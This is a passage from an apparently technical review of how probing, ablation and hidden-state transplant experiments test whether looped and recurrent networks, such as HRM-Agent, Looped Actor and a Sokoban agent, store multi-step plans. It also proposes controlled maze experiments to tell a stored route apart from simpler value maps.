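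Rusch and colleagues conclude that looping sharpens the agent's nearby decisions while it builds a coarse representation of a long plan. The results clearly support the first claim. It is also fair to call the representation coarse, since a probe predicts the sixteenth push from it correctly three times in ten, but it is less clear that the representation amounts to a plan. Someone overseeing the agent could often learn which box it should push next, but not much about how it will finish the level.

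### More loops for longer solutions

The number of loops also varies with the level. In episodes that Looped Actor solved, it averaged about 6 loops when one push remained and more than 10 when 19 remained. In failed episodes, the number of loops had no meaningful relation to the number of pushes left.

These extra loops are useful. Rusch and colleagues also trained and tested agents with a fixed number of loops. Agents with 4 or 8 loops did substantially worse than the adaptive agent, and those with 16 did equally well. The adaptive agent stopped before its sixteenth loop in more than 95% of cases.

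This fits an agent that makes longer plans when it needs them, but it also fits a search that spreads outward from the goal and produces only a value map, because that search needs more rounds when the goal is further away. Positions with more pushes remaining also tend to have more boxes out of place, which could make the next action harder to choose regardless of plan length.

### Probes that do the planning themselves

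If a hidden state contains a complete copy of the maze, a powerful enough probe could learn to search it for a route. The probe's predictions would then be correct even if the network had never planned anything.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They were probing ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever it appeared. These tags were unrelated to anything ELMo had learned, so a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

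| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the largest could have learned almost any labelling. The check can also change which hidden states look most informative. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity. Comparisons between loops could also depend on which measure is used.

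In a maze, squares near the middle lie on more routes than squares in the corners, so a probe can beat chance just by recognising which square it is reading. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a hidden state's position in a chain of thought helps to predict whether transplanting it will work. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. For mazes, this would mean shuffling each square's labels among different mazes. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that central squares are on more routes, but it could learn nothing about the route through a particular maze.

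*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot contain the information needed to predict random labels. In that paper, one probing method scored 74% on random tags, even though other tests had suggested it was the least able to learn a task by itself. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the probe learned the task itself, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as inconclusive.

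Another check is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* with Leela, a strong chess network that picks a move in a single pass. On puzzles that Leela solves, their probe predicted where a piece would land two turns later (the player's next move after the opponent's reply) with 92% accuracy. With a randomly weighted network, the accuracy was only 15%, so the probe's own training can't explain all of its accuracy on Leela.

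However, an untrained network lacks everything learned in training, not only plans. For instance, it has not learned which pieces are under attack, and a probe could use that information in a trained network to guess a later move. Rusch and colleagues report no untrained-network baseline or control task for Looped Actor.

A researcher can also vary the size of the probe. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with a language model that walks through grid mazes, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their four-layer probe did not consistently beat their two-layer one, which they take as a sign that the probes were not navigating by themselves. That inference is reasonable, but they trained the probes on only 3,000 walks, so the larger one may have lacked the data to learn navigation.

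### The best route and the agent's own route

Rusch and colleagues trained their probe on optimal solutions from a search program, so its labels don't include any bad pushes the agent plans to make. Looped Actor fails some levels, so the probe's score could understate how much information the hidden state contains about the agent's actual future moves.

The opposite error is also possible, because a network can represent a good line of play and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move was Leela's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. On these puzzles, a probe could still predict the later move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Treating the decoded line as Leela's intended play would therefore have given the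 wrong next move on these puzzles.

Arghal and colleagues, with their maze walker, and Bush and colleagues, with their Sokoban agent, instead used the agent's own later moves as labels. The probe then has to predict what the agent does, including its mistakes. These labels are better for testing whether the state holds the agent's plan, although the agent may change its plan after its state is saved and before it makes the move used as the label.

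### Correct moves that do not make a route

Suppose the goal in the two-route maze is two squares lower, so that both ways round take twelve moves:

| | Moves 1–2 | Moves 3–4 | Moves 5–10 | Moves 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper route | right | up | right | down |
| Lower route | right | down | right | up |

Separate probes for move 3 and move 11 might both predict "up". Each prediction matches an optimal route, but no optimal route contains both. If the state held only a value map, nothing in it would make both predictions match the same route.

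Separate scores for each push are weak evidence of how often several pushes are decodable in the same level. If Looped Actor's next push is decodable in 75% of levels and its fourth in 45%, both could be decodable in as few as 20% of levels or as many as 45%. To find out whether the pushes form one plan, a researcher would have to check whether the agent could carry out the whole decoded sequence.

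Arghal and colleagues used a stricter score for this reason. Their probe predicts ten moves at once, without using its earlier predictions to work out later ones, and scores only if every move up to a given point is right. This was its accuracy on hidden states from just before the model wrote out its reasoning:

| | First move | First five moves | First seven moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer probe | 41.5% | 7.3% | 3.8% |
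| Random guessing | 25% | 0.1% | 0.006% |

After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but for sequences of five or more moves the probe did better on the earlier states. As in Looped Actor, further computation mostly helped with the nearest decision, though here it also seems to have made more distant moves harder to decode.

### Later moves without a plan

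Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. If the goal is down and to the right and the route uses only those two moves, a probe that picks between them at random will get five moves in a row right about 3% of the time. That is about thirty times as often as a probe that picks among all four directions. Other probes on the same model could locate both the agent and the goal to within about two squares on average, so a good part of the 7.3% may come from information about roughly where the goal is.

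Single moves are even easier to guess this way. In the original two-route maze with the door open, eight of the ten moves on the shortest route are to the right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would score 80% without any information about the route.

Future words might be predictable from a language model's hidden state for two reasons, which *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful later. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the current word happens to help with later ones too. For a maze agent, "the goal is to the right" would be a breadcrumb, since it helps with both the current move and later ones. The paper's experiments found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless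 Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested Gemma 2 by predicting words several places ahead, and found that the features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that served the current word.

Maps can do much more than breadcrumbs. Suppose the state records every square's distance from the agent and its distance to the goal. In the two-route maze with the door open, these add up to 10 on every square of the shortest route:

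| Square | Distance from A | Distance to G | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, the fork | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Top left corner | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Bottom left corner | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Square below the goal | 11 | 1 | 12 |

On every square off the route, the distances to the start and goal add up to 12 or 14. A linear probe can add the two distances and compare the sum with the length of the shortest route, even if the network never did. The probe could therefore mark the route perfectly even though neither distance map singles it out. This is a realistic concern because these distances are natural for a maze network to compute, and Rodrigues and Kang included both among their probe targets for HRM.

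Equally short routes can help separate the two possibilities. When both routes take twelve moves, the sum is 12 along each, so the maps cannot show which one the agent will take. If a probe could predict the choice before the agent reached the fork, the hidden state would contain something more specific than the maps.

### Agents that plan and agents that do not

These problems would matter less if probes could predict later moves only in agents that plan. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared three kinds of agent. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, by trying moves in a learned model of their environment. DRC, the recurrent network from the earlier Sokoban experiments, may plan implicitly. IMPALA was the non-planning agent.

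The plans of the explicitly planning agents were especially informative for predicting their actions. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately. An improvement over the input alone is the main evidence for Looped Actor, but it also occurred with IMPALA, which was chosen as an example of an agent that does not plan.

This has at least two possible explanations. IMPALA may have learned to look ahead a little, despite its label. Or its activations may help because they contain features, such as which boxes can move, that a predictor would otherwise have to learn from the raw board.

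The modest result for DRC doesn't rule out a plan either, because a general-purpose predictor can miss a plan if it isn't designed to read the part of the state that holds it. Bush and colleagues later decoded plans from a DRC agent by reading its state one square at a time.

### The same test on HRM-Agent

HRM-Agent suits a square-by-square probe because each hidden state has one 64-number vector for every cell of the observation. Each square's label could be a direction of entry or "never", as in Bush and colleagues' work. With five labels, a linear probe would need only 320 weights (64 × 5), far too few to search a maze by itself. The vectors may already combine information from the whole maze, but the network would have done that before the probe read them.

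The random maze is a better environment than the four rooms for testing whether future moves can be decoded from the hidden state. The four rooms never change, so a probe could learn the usual routes between them, and testing it on new episodes would not reveal that it had done so.

The doors complicate the labels because an agent's later moves would often reflect doors that had not yet opened or closed when its state was saved. In the random maze, no door would change in only about 8% of ten-move walks (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, for five doors over ten steps). To avoid this problem, the experimenter could copy the maze when the state is saved, freeze the copy's doors and let the agent finish its walk there. Outside training the agent makes no random moves, so this would show what it was going to do if no doors changed. The experimenter would have to exclude walks in which the closed doors left no way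 to the goal.

Accuracy would be misleading because a ten-move route enters only 10 of the 121 cells, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right 92% of the time. Bush and colleagues instead used the macro F1 score, which is calculated for each label separately and then averaged. The same probe would score only about 0.19 out of 1 on this measure.

The experimenter would train separate probes on z_H and z_L after each recurrent step, for both the carried and the reset agents, and would repeat this on the input, on an untrained HRM-Agent and with shuffled labels. The most important comparison would be with a probe that receives the two distance maps calculated by a search program. If probes on the hidden states did no better than this one, Dang and Rawlinson would still lack evidence of a stored route. Another probe could be trained to predict the best move on every square, including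 those the agent never visits, to test for a best-move map.

Such probes could also test for continuity between moves. When a door closes on the agent's route, a probe could show whether the carried state still contains the old route after the first recurrent step and how the new route then replaces it, neither of which the distance curves can show.

The most revealing cases would be mazes with equally short routes. Suppose the two-route maze with the lower goal also has a door on its lower route. In one run, the upper door starts closed, so the agent heads for the lower route. In another, the lower door starts closed, so the agent heads for the upper route. In both runs, the two doors are open by the time the agent is one square from the fork.

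The two runs now have the same observation, the same next move and the same distances to the goal. A reset agent would behave identically in both, because it starts each move from the same vector. If a probe on a carried agent decoded the lower route in the first run and the upper route in the second, and the agent then took those routes, the result would be hard to explain unless the hidden state contained a particular route.

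## Changing the hidden state to see whether the route changes

A probe can read a route from a part of the hidden state that the agent doesn't use to choose its moves. Suppose an agent stands at the fork F in the original two-route maze, with the door open, and its hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the shortest route turns up at F and −1 if it turns down. The second is the value of the square above minus the value of the square below, 0.74 − 0.66 = 0.08. The output network uses only the second number and moves the agent up when it is positive and down when it is negative. A probe could read the route perfectly from the first number, but setting that number to −1 would not change the agent's move. Setting the second to −0.06, its value when the door is closed, would send the agent down.

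To find out which parts of a hidden state matter, an experimenter has to change them. Ablation shows whether the network still works without a part, while a transplant shows whether the output follows what the experimenter put in. The transplant is the more specific test because many kinds of damage could make an agent walk badly, but few would make it take one particular other route.

### Deleting the direction a probe reads

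Rodrigues and Kang tried both on the published HRM, using Maze-Hard. They always ran all 16 segments, numbered 0 to 15.

One of their probes predicted whether the route HRM would draw from its current state was valid, meaning that it joined start and goal without branching or crossing a wall. The probe was 95.7% accurate from the final z_H and 92.1% accurate from the final z_L. But HRM's final routes were valid in about 92% to 93.5% of mazes, depending on the sample, so a probe that always predicted "valid" would have been about as accurate. The label also doesn't record where the route goes.

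Another probe, which came closer to reading a route, predicted whether a cell lay on the shortest path, with 98.8% accuracy from the final z_H and 98.9% from z_L. The z_H accuracy had to be high, because HRM's output matrix computes the route from z_H. The z_L accuracy is more interesting, because the output matrix never takes z_L as input.

Rodrigues and Kang then deleted what the probes had found. A linear probe has a direction w, scaled to length 1, and this rule removes everything along it:

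```
z ← z − (z · w) w
```

If z is (3, 1) and w is (1, 0), removing w's direction from z leaves (0, 1), which has no component along w for the probe to use. Removing the probes' directions hardly affected HRM and did no more damage than removing random ones. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM does not depend on these directions in particular.

That is a fair conclusion about the directions, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the information. Each cell's vector has 512 numbers, so removing a random direction removes on average 1/512 of its squared length, or about 0.2%, which should be harmless. Removing a probe's direction was about as harmless. We would see this if HRM didn't use the information, but also if the vector contained a second copy of it. Suppose two of the 512 numbers are both 1 on the route and −1 off it, and the probe uses only the first. Deleting the first leaves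 the second for HRM's later layers to use.

HRM shows signs of such redundancy. Rodrigues and Kang trained each probe five times and compared the directions. For dead ends, junctions, corners on the path and closeness to the start or goal, the probes for z_H were 78% to 85% accurate, but the average cosine between their directions was only 0.02 to 0.19. If equally good probes point in nearly unrelated directions, deleting one direction probably leaves the information readable. For the shortest path itself the average cosine was 0.77, so redundancy is a less convincing explanation there. A stricter test would delete a direction, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe succeeds.

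They also removed features in larger groups. They chose from 2,048 features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each state as a combination of a few features. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of valid paths by 2.99 percentage points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.35. So a larger deletion does some harm, but the choice of features made no clear difference.

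Replacing the state's component along a group of directions, instead of deleting it along one, can give a very different result. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, studied a looped transformer that answers questions by following ten stored facts in a chain, each leading from one entity to the next. They used a probe to find a group of directions that distinguish the entities, then replaced the state's component along those directions with the component from a donor run that had reached a different entity. When they did this at the start of the second to fifth loops, the model gave the answer that follows from the donor's entity in 79% to 97% of cases. That was 67.5 to 81.6 percentage points more often than with random groups of the same size. Probes can therefore find content that a looped network uses, and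 HRM's negative result may be due as much to the deletion of single directions as to HRM itself.

### Deleting or replacing a whole state

Rodrigues and Kang's larger interventions had much larger effects. In some runs they set one of HRM's two states to zero, and in others they replaced it with the corresponding state from a different maze:

| Intervention | Change in valid paths (percentage points) |
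|---|---|
| Zero z_H in every segment | −32.5 |
| Zero z_L in every segment | −8.5 |
| Zero z_H in the last segment only | −38.5 |
| Zero z_L in any single segment | −4.5 at most |
| z_H from another maze, segment 4 | −0.8 |
| z_H from another maze, last segment | −26 |
| z_L from another maze, segment 4 or later | −43 to −56 |

Most of this effect would not have shown up in the share of correct output symbols. Zeroing z_H in every segment lowered that share by only 0.8 points, because most cells are walls or open floor that HRM just has to copy.

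HRM still drew a valid path in 61% of mazes when z_H was zeroed in every segment. If the zeros had gone straight to the output network, every cell would have received the same symbol and no path would have been valid, so HRM must have rebuilt z_H after each deletion. It probably used information in z_L to do this, since an undisturbed HRM has a valid path in only 24.7% of mazes after its first segment. When z_L was zeroed instead, HRM drew a valid path in 85% of mazes. Each state can evidently make up for much of the loss of the other, which is another reason to expect little effect from deleting one direction.

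Zeroing HRM's hidden state may do damage partly because the input is unusual. HRM rescales its vectors after every layer, so its layers never normally receive a vector of zeros. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) gives an example from a language model that does some of its reasoning in hidden states. On problems that the model normally solved, zeroing those states cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%. Replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered accuracy by only 9.5 points, although the random vectors contained no more information about the problem than the zeros did.

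In the table, removing z_L for one segment does little harm to HRM's paths, but replacing it with the z_L from another maze ruins about half of them. Rodrigues and Kang infer that z_L carries the intermediate path, while z_H matters most at the final readout.

However, a z_L transplanted from another maze brings that maze's layout along with any planned path. Their probes read walls and free cells from z_L with 100% accuracy. After the transplant, the walls in z_L conflict with those in HRM's input, so HRM might fail to draw a valid path even if z_L held no route.

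The measurement also can't show whether the donor's route was transferred. On the recipient's maze, that route would run through walls and count as invalid, just as a random path would. Showing a transfer would require comparing the output with the donor's route and subtracting the overlap expected between unrelated mazes. On Sudoku, Rodrigues and Kang examined what replaced the right answer. A z_H from another puzzle shifted the output towards that puzzle's constraints and even overwrote some of the digits printed in the recipient puzzle. This is much better evidence that a solution moved with the state, but they don't report the equivalent for mazes.

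### How far a change to one cell spreads

Replacing a whole state is a crude intervention because it changes every cell at once. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, instead added random noise to the vector for one cell and measured how much the vectors for other cells changed as a result. They call the share of the change that stays nearby its locality:

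```
locality = change in nearby cells / change in all cells
```

In mazes, Miyanishi and Morimura counted an effect as nearby if it fell on the changed cell or on cells one step away along the path. For changes within HRM's slow state, z_H, the nearby share of the effect was 0.373. An even spread would have given 0.026, or roughly three cells out of a route of 115. The effect did spread further over repeated cycles.

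This fits poorly with the idea that the slow state plans globally while the fast one handles details. Miyanishi and Morimura suggest that z_H writes local summaries, which repeated updates combine into a larger structure. That structure could be a route built piece by piece, but a value map spreading from the goal would also grow through local updates. The experiment uses noise, which has no particular content, so it can show how far a cell's influence reaches but not what information the cell passes on.

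They also found that HRM's states change most sharply at the start on mazes, and that the output decoded after the first step already resembles the final solution. This fits Rodrigues and Kang's counts, in which valid paths rose from 24.7% to 88.7% with one further update and then levelled off near 93%. Freezing either state from segment 4 onwards made almost no difference. Experimenters who want to study how HRM forms a route therefore have to intervene very early, because later interventions mostly test how it stores a route it already has.

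### Problems that differ by one swap

The trouble with a donor from an unrelated maze is that everything differs at once. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, avoided this with pairs of problems that differ in a single respect. Their network reads a shuffled list of one-way links between nodes, and then has to say which of two candidates it is possible to reach from a starting node r. In a shortened version of one of their pairs, the candidates are P and Q:

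```
original                       after the swap

r → a → b → c → P              r → a → b → g → Q
s → e → f → g → Q              s → e → f → c → P
```

The swap exchanges the ends of the third links in the two chains, so the correct answer changes from P to Q. Every node keeps the same number of links in and out. This matters because Cheng and Zhang had found that the answers of some of their other networks depended partly on how many links led to each candidate.

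The network is closely related to a looped transformer. It has four layers, and after processing the problem it feeds its last output vector back in as its next input until it has produced six vectors. It computes its answer from those six vectors alone. Each vector takes a new position instead of replacing the previous one, and Cheng and Zhang leave open whether looped transformers learn the same method.

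For each pair, they measured the distance between the two runs' vectors at each thinking step and subtracted the distance at the first step. They also replaced the first run's vector at a chosen step with the second run's, left the original links in place, let the network compute the remaining vectors, and checked whether it now gave the second problem's answer.

Swaps near the start of the chain took effect at early thinking steps, and those further along only at later ones. In one set of eight-link problems with the swap at the fourth link, the transplant raised the share of answers that switched by up to 69.9 percentage points. When Cheng and Zhang cut the network's recurrent part from 20 components to 8, the same transplant still raised that share by up to 63.9 points. With random sets of 8 components, the effect largely vanished.

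The two measurements are more informative together than either is alone:

| | Transplant does not change the answer | Transplant changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **States close together** | The network has not registered the swap, or has registered it only faintly | A small part of the state controls the answer |
| **States far apart** | The state records the swap, but what follows does not depend on that record | The state records the swap, and what follows depends on it |

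Distances alone can't distinguish the two entries in each row. The copying network from earlier, which only stores its observation, would belong at the bottom left. A planning agent could fall at the top right if its route accounts for only a small share of the variance, and a distance curve would then make it look as if nothing important had changed.

The timing suggests that each vector in Cheng and Zhang's network records how far a search from r has got. A distant swap has no effect until the later steps, whereas an early vector that contained the finished route would differ between the two problems wherever the swap was. In the example, a search reaches b after two links in both versions, and the next link takes it to c in one and g in the other. Putting the second run's vector into the first at that point makes the search continue from g, and the original links lead from there to Q.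 Cheng and Zhang also found that similarities between the vectors tracked similarities between the sets of nodes that such a search reaches at each depth. The network can cover more than one link per step, since six vectors are enough for problems with up to twelve links.

So this network passes a demanding transplant test even though its hidden state apparently holds a search frontier, one of the six possible contents listed earlier. It doesn't need a route, because its task is only to find where r leads. Likewise, a transplant that redirects HRM-Agent's next move would not show whether its hidden state contains a route, so the moves after the next one matter.

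### A place on the way or a finished answer

Transplanting a hidden state from one run into another can show whether it holds an intermediate result or a finished answer, provided the two runs have different steps left to do. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) gave looped transformers a starting entity and a list of relations to apply in order. Suppose the donor run has reached Ada, and the next relation on the recipient's list is "teacher". The recipient should give the donor's final answer if the transplanted state holds that answer, but move on to Ada's teacher if the state holds only the current entity. In one of their two models, the recipient moved on to the next entity with high accuracy, even at later positions than any in training, so the transplanted state held an intermediate result.

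In Massoli and colleagues' experiment, donor and recipient have the same steps left, so both possibilities lead to the same answer, but the timing still distinguished them. After transplants in the first four loops, the model almost never predicted the donor's answer before the fifth loop (0.4% of cases at most), and then did so in 77% to 98% of cases, so the later loops evidently had to compute it. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for a looped transformer that follows links around a ring of 16 nodes. The nodes along the way became readable in order, a few layers apart, and transplants from runs with a different starting node showed that the final answer depended on them.

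An experimenter can also adjust a hidden state directly, without a donor. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) kept the network's weights fixed and trained linear maps that alter the hidden state just before one extra loop. The network had already followed eight links through a graph. Without a map, the extra loop moved it one link further in 48.2% of cases. One map raised this to 99.6%, and another made it move two links in 98.2% of cases.

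The map treats each token separately, so it cannot look up links in the graph. The network's own layers have to do that. Wu and colleagues traced much of the effect to attention, the part of a transformer that controls which positions each position takes information from. Copying the attention pattern from a two-link run into a one-link run raised the share of two-link answers from 0.1% to 65.9%.

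The hidden state can therefore control what the same weights do next, at least in these networks. A stored plan would need this to work, but it is far from enough to show that a plan exists. The maps selected how far to go but not which direction, and their control weakened with reuse. By the third extra loop, the one-link map was right 56.3% of the time and the two-link map 23.6%. The maps were also trained to produce this effect, whereas a donor state comes from the network's ordinary running. A trained map can show what a state is able to control, but it might do so with states that the network would never reach by itself.

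### A matched pair of door changes

Dang and Rawlinson pooled door changes that alter the route with those that don't. A matched pair would separate them while keeping everything else nearly equal. Here is the two-route maze with the goal two squares lower and a door on each route, U on the upper one and L on the lower:

```
#  #  .  .  .  U  .  .  .
#  #  .  #  #  #  #  #  .
A  B  F  #  #  #  #  #  G
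#  #  .  #  #  #  #  #  .
#  #  .  .  .  L  .  .  .
```

An agent with a carried state starts at A with both doors open, and both routes take twelve moves. The experimenter saves the agent's state and, as before, uses a copy of the maze with frozen doors to find out which way the agent would turn at F. Suppose it would turn upward. The experimenter then runs two versions from the saved state. In one, U closes as the agent arrives at B, and in the other L closes.

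| | U closes | L closes |
|---|---|---|
| Door symbols that change | 1 | 1 |
| Best move at B | right | right |
| Correct return for that move, if the doors stay put | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shortest route from B | lower, 11 moves | upper, 11 moves |
| A stored upper route | has to change | can stay |
| A value map | changes on the upper side | changes by the same amount on the lower side |

Even the distance the state moves is useful here. If the state held only return estimates or a record of the doors, it should move equally far in both versions. It should also move equally far if it held a value map, because the two closures are mirror images. If it stored the upper route, it should move further when U closes. A best-move map is harder to rule out, because five of its arrows would turn when U closes and only four when L closes, with the extra one at F. The two doors would swap roles in trials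 where the agent was going to turn down, so including those trials would cancel out any tendency of the network to react more strongly to one door.

Next, at B, after the loop has finished, the experimenter transplants the hidden state from the run in which U closed into the run in which L closed. Both states favour a move to the right, so the turn at F is the first move that could show whether the transplant changed the route.

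This pair also avoids the main problem with Rodrigues and Kang's maze transplants, because donor and recipient have the same walls, goal and position, and each cell's vector goes to the same cell in the other run. The experimenter should transplant z_H and z_L separately as well as together, since HRM's two states responded very differently to foreign content.

### When the next observation undoes the transplant

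At F, the agent receives a new observation showing that the lower door is closed. Dang and Rawlinson's settings allow up to eight recurrent steps per observation, and the observation enters again at every fast update. HRM-Agent therefore has many chances to compute the upper route afresh, and a good agent should, because the transplanted route leads to a closed door. If it takes the upper route, we cannot tell whether the donor's state contained no route or contained one that the network replaced.

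Looped networks can recover from a change to their hidden state. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that after a concept was altered in the second loop only, later loops recomputed it from the original text and partly restored the original answer. On mazes, inserting a foreign z_H barely harmed HRM's paths unless it was inserted in the last segment. On Sudoku, it changed the output at every segment tested.

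Repeating the transplant at F would not solve the problem. By then the donor's state favours a move down, so the recipient would go down even if the state contained nothing beyond the next move. Using agents that reset their hidden state after every move would not help either, because a transplant at B cannot affect their turn at F.

A better approach is to use the paired runs proposed earlier for probes, where nothing the network observes should cause it to replace the transplanted route. A different door starts closed in each run, but both doors are open and the observations are identical by the time the agents reach B. The experimenter would first check that the two agents turn different ways without a transplant. If they don't, the network makes the same choice in both runs, and there is no difference in route to transfer.

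Suppose two agents pass through B, and one would later turn up while the other would turn down. The experimenter swaps their hidden states at B. If each agent then makes the other's turn, neither the observation, the next move nor an up-to-date value map could explain the change. The carried state would have determined a turn that the agent had not yet made.

An outdated record of the doors could have the same result. If the donor's state still marked U as closed, the recipient might turn downward to avoid it. Running some extra loops on the new observation before the swap would give the record time to update, and a probe for the doors could check whether it had. Another safeguard is to replace only the directions identified by a probe for later moves, and to compare the effect with that of replacing random sets of directions of the same size.

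Massoli and colleagues also used donors that had reached the same entity as the recipient by a different chain of relations, and these left the answer unchanged in more than 99.5% of cases. A similar control here would use a donor that is about to take the same route as the recipient but has a different door history. If that transplant also changed the turn, something other than the route would be responsible.

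Even a clear success at F would show only that the state held a choice two moves ahead. A longer maze could have a second fork on each route, again with two equally short continuations. If the donor's state contained the whole route, the recipient should follow the donor's choice at both forks. If the recipient follows the donor at the first fork but chooses independently at the second, the state may have held only the next turn, or the observations in between may have erased the rest. Varying the distance to the second fork would help distinguish these explanations, because gradual erasure should weaken the effect as that distance grows.

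Editing individual cells would be more precise still. HRM-Agent has a separate vector for each cell, so an experimenter could leave the vector at F alone and change only those further along the route, much as Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent by editing its state at chosen squares. If the agent then turned differently at F, its choice would have to depend on what the state holds about those later cells.

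## A recurrent network in which a stored plan has been found: the Sokoban agent

Researchers have run several of these tests on DRC, Guez and colleagues' Sokoban agent, and found a plan in its hidden state. Bush and colleagues decoded routes from it and steered the agent by editing them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues then worked out how the network's weights construct such routes.

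### Three layers, three passes and a carried state

Each Boxoban level has four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 playing area surrounded by a wall. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and moving into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The agent typically receives a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 per move. As with HRM-Agent, training doesn't require the agent to produce a route.

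DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, has three layers. Each layer has 32 channels, which are maps of the board with one number per square. A layer updates the numbers at a square by combining them with those at the eight surrounding squares, using the same weights all over the board. The 3-by-3 block of weights that connects one channel to another is called a kernel. Each update also uses a summary of the whole board, so some information can cross the board quickly.

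The three layers run three times on each observation before the agent moves, and the observation enters every layer each time. The hidden state then carries over to the next environment step, so DRC is a looped network with a carried state. In that respect it resembles HRM-Agent more than Looped Actor does.

The two groups trained separate copies of the agent, Bush and colleagues for 250 million moves and Taufeeque and colleagues for about 2 billion. Their shared findings are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

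### Reading the plan one square at a time

Bush and colleagues gave every square two labels, based on what the agent went on to do. One label records from which side the agent will next step onto the square. The other records which way the agent will next push a box off it. Either label is "never" if the agent does not go on to make that move.

Each probe maps the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square to one of five answers, so it has only 160 weights (32 × 5). The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. The probes on the hidden state did far better than probes that used the observation instead.

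That comparison is not very demanding, because the observation probe also receives only one square as input. This input shows whether the square contains a wall or a box, but not where the nearest target is. Beating the observation probe shows that the network has brought information about the rest of the board to each square, but a value map would do that too.

When the researchers let the probes read a 3-by-3 patch instead of one square, the observation probe improved a lot, but the hidden-state probe hardly improved. DRC evidently stores most of what it has computed about a square's future at that square's position in the hidden state.

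When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly form connected paths that link particular boxes to particular targets. These paths change as the network computes. In some handmade levels, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target, but a few passes later they led one of those boxes to a different target.

Bush and colleagues tested whether more computation improves the plan by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra passes. The probes' macro F1 scores rose over those passes, so the decoded plan predicted what the agent later did more accurately.

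The extra passes also help the agent play. Bush and colleagues built levels with one box beside a target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. To solve at least half, it needed two waiting moves when the corridor was ten squares long and three when it was fourteen. This timing fits either a growing path or a value map spreading back along the corridor.

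### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues next used the probes' weights to edit the hidden state. For each possible answer, a probe has a list of 32 weights, w, and adding w to the numbers stored at a square pushes the probe towards that answer:

```
g(x, y) ← g(x, y) + w
```

The researchers designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path and normally took the short one. At every environment step, they added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short path. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path, until the agent stepped onto it. In another 200 levels, they did the same with a short and a long route for a box. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route.

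| Longer way taken | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights had about the same overall size as the probe weights, and they worked surprisingly often. A likely reason is that these levels offer only two routes, so almost any disturbance that spoils the short one leaves the long one. The results also varied widely between random sets. In layer 3, the standard deviation for the agent's path was 37.9 points over five sets, which is possible only if at least one set sent the agent the long way in more than two-thirds of the levels.

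The box results in layer 3 are more convincing, because random weights almost never worked there. Bush and colleagues also edited only the long route, leaving the short one alone. Success fell in both kinds of level, but much less for boxes than for the agent's path. The researchers suggest that the network chooses the agent's path largely by avoiding squares marked "never".

An experiment on the corridor trap comes closest to the cell-by-cell edit proposed for HRM-Agent. Without waiting moves, the agent failed all 200 of these levels. Bush and colleagues then edited the square at the corridor's mouth, adding the weights for the agent stepping onto it on its way in. In layer 2, this was highly successful, with the agent pushing the first box out of the way and then solving the level. Editing in a later move therefore changed the agent's earlier actions.

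### Edits that last and edits that do not

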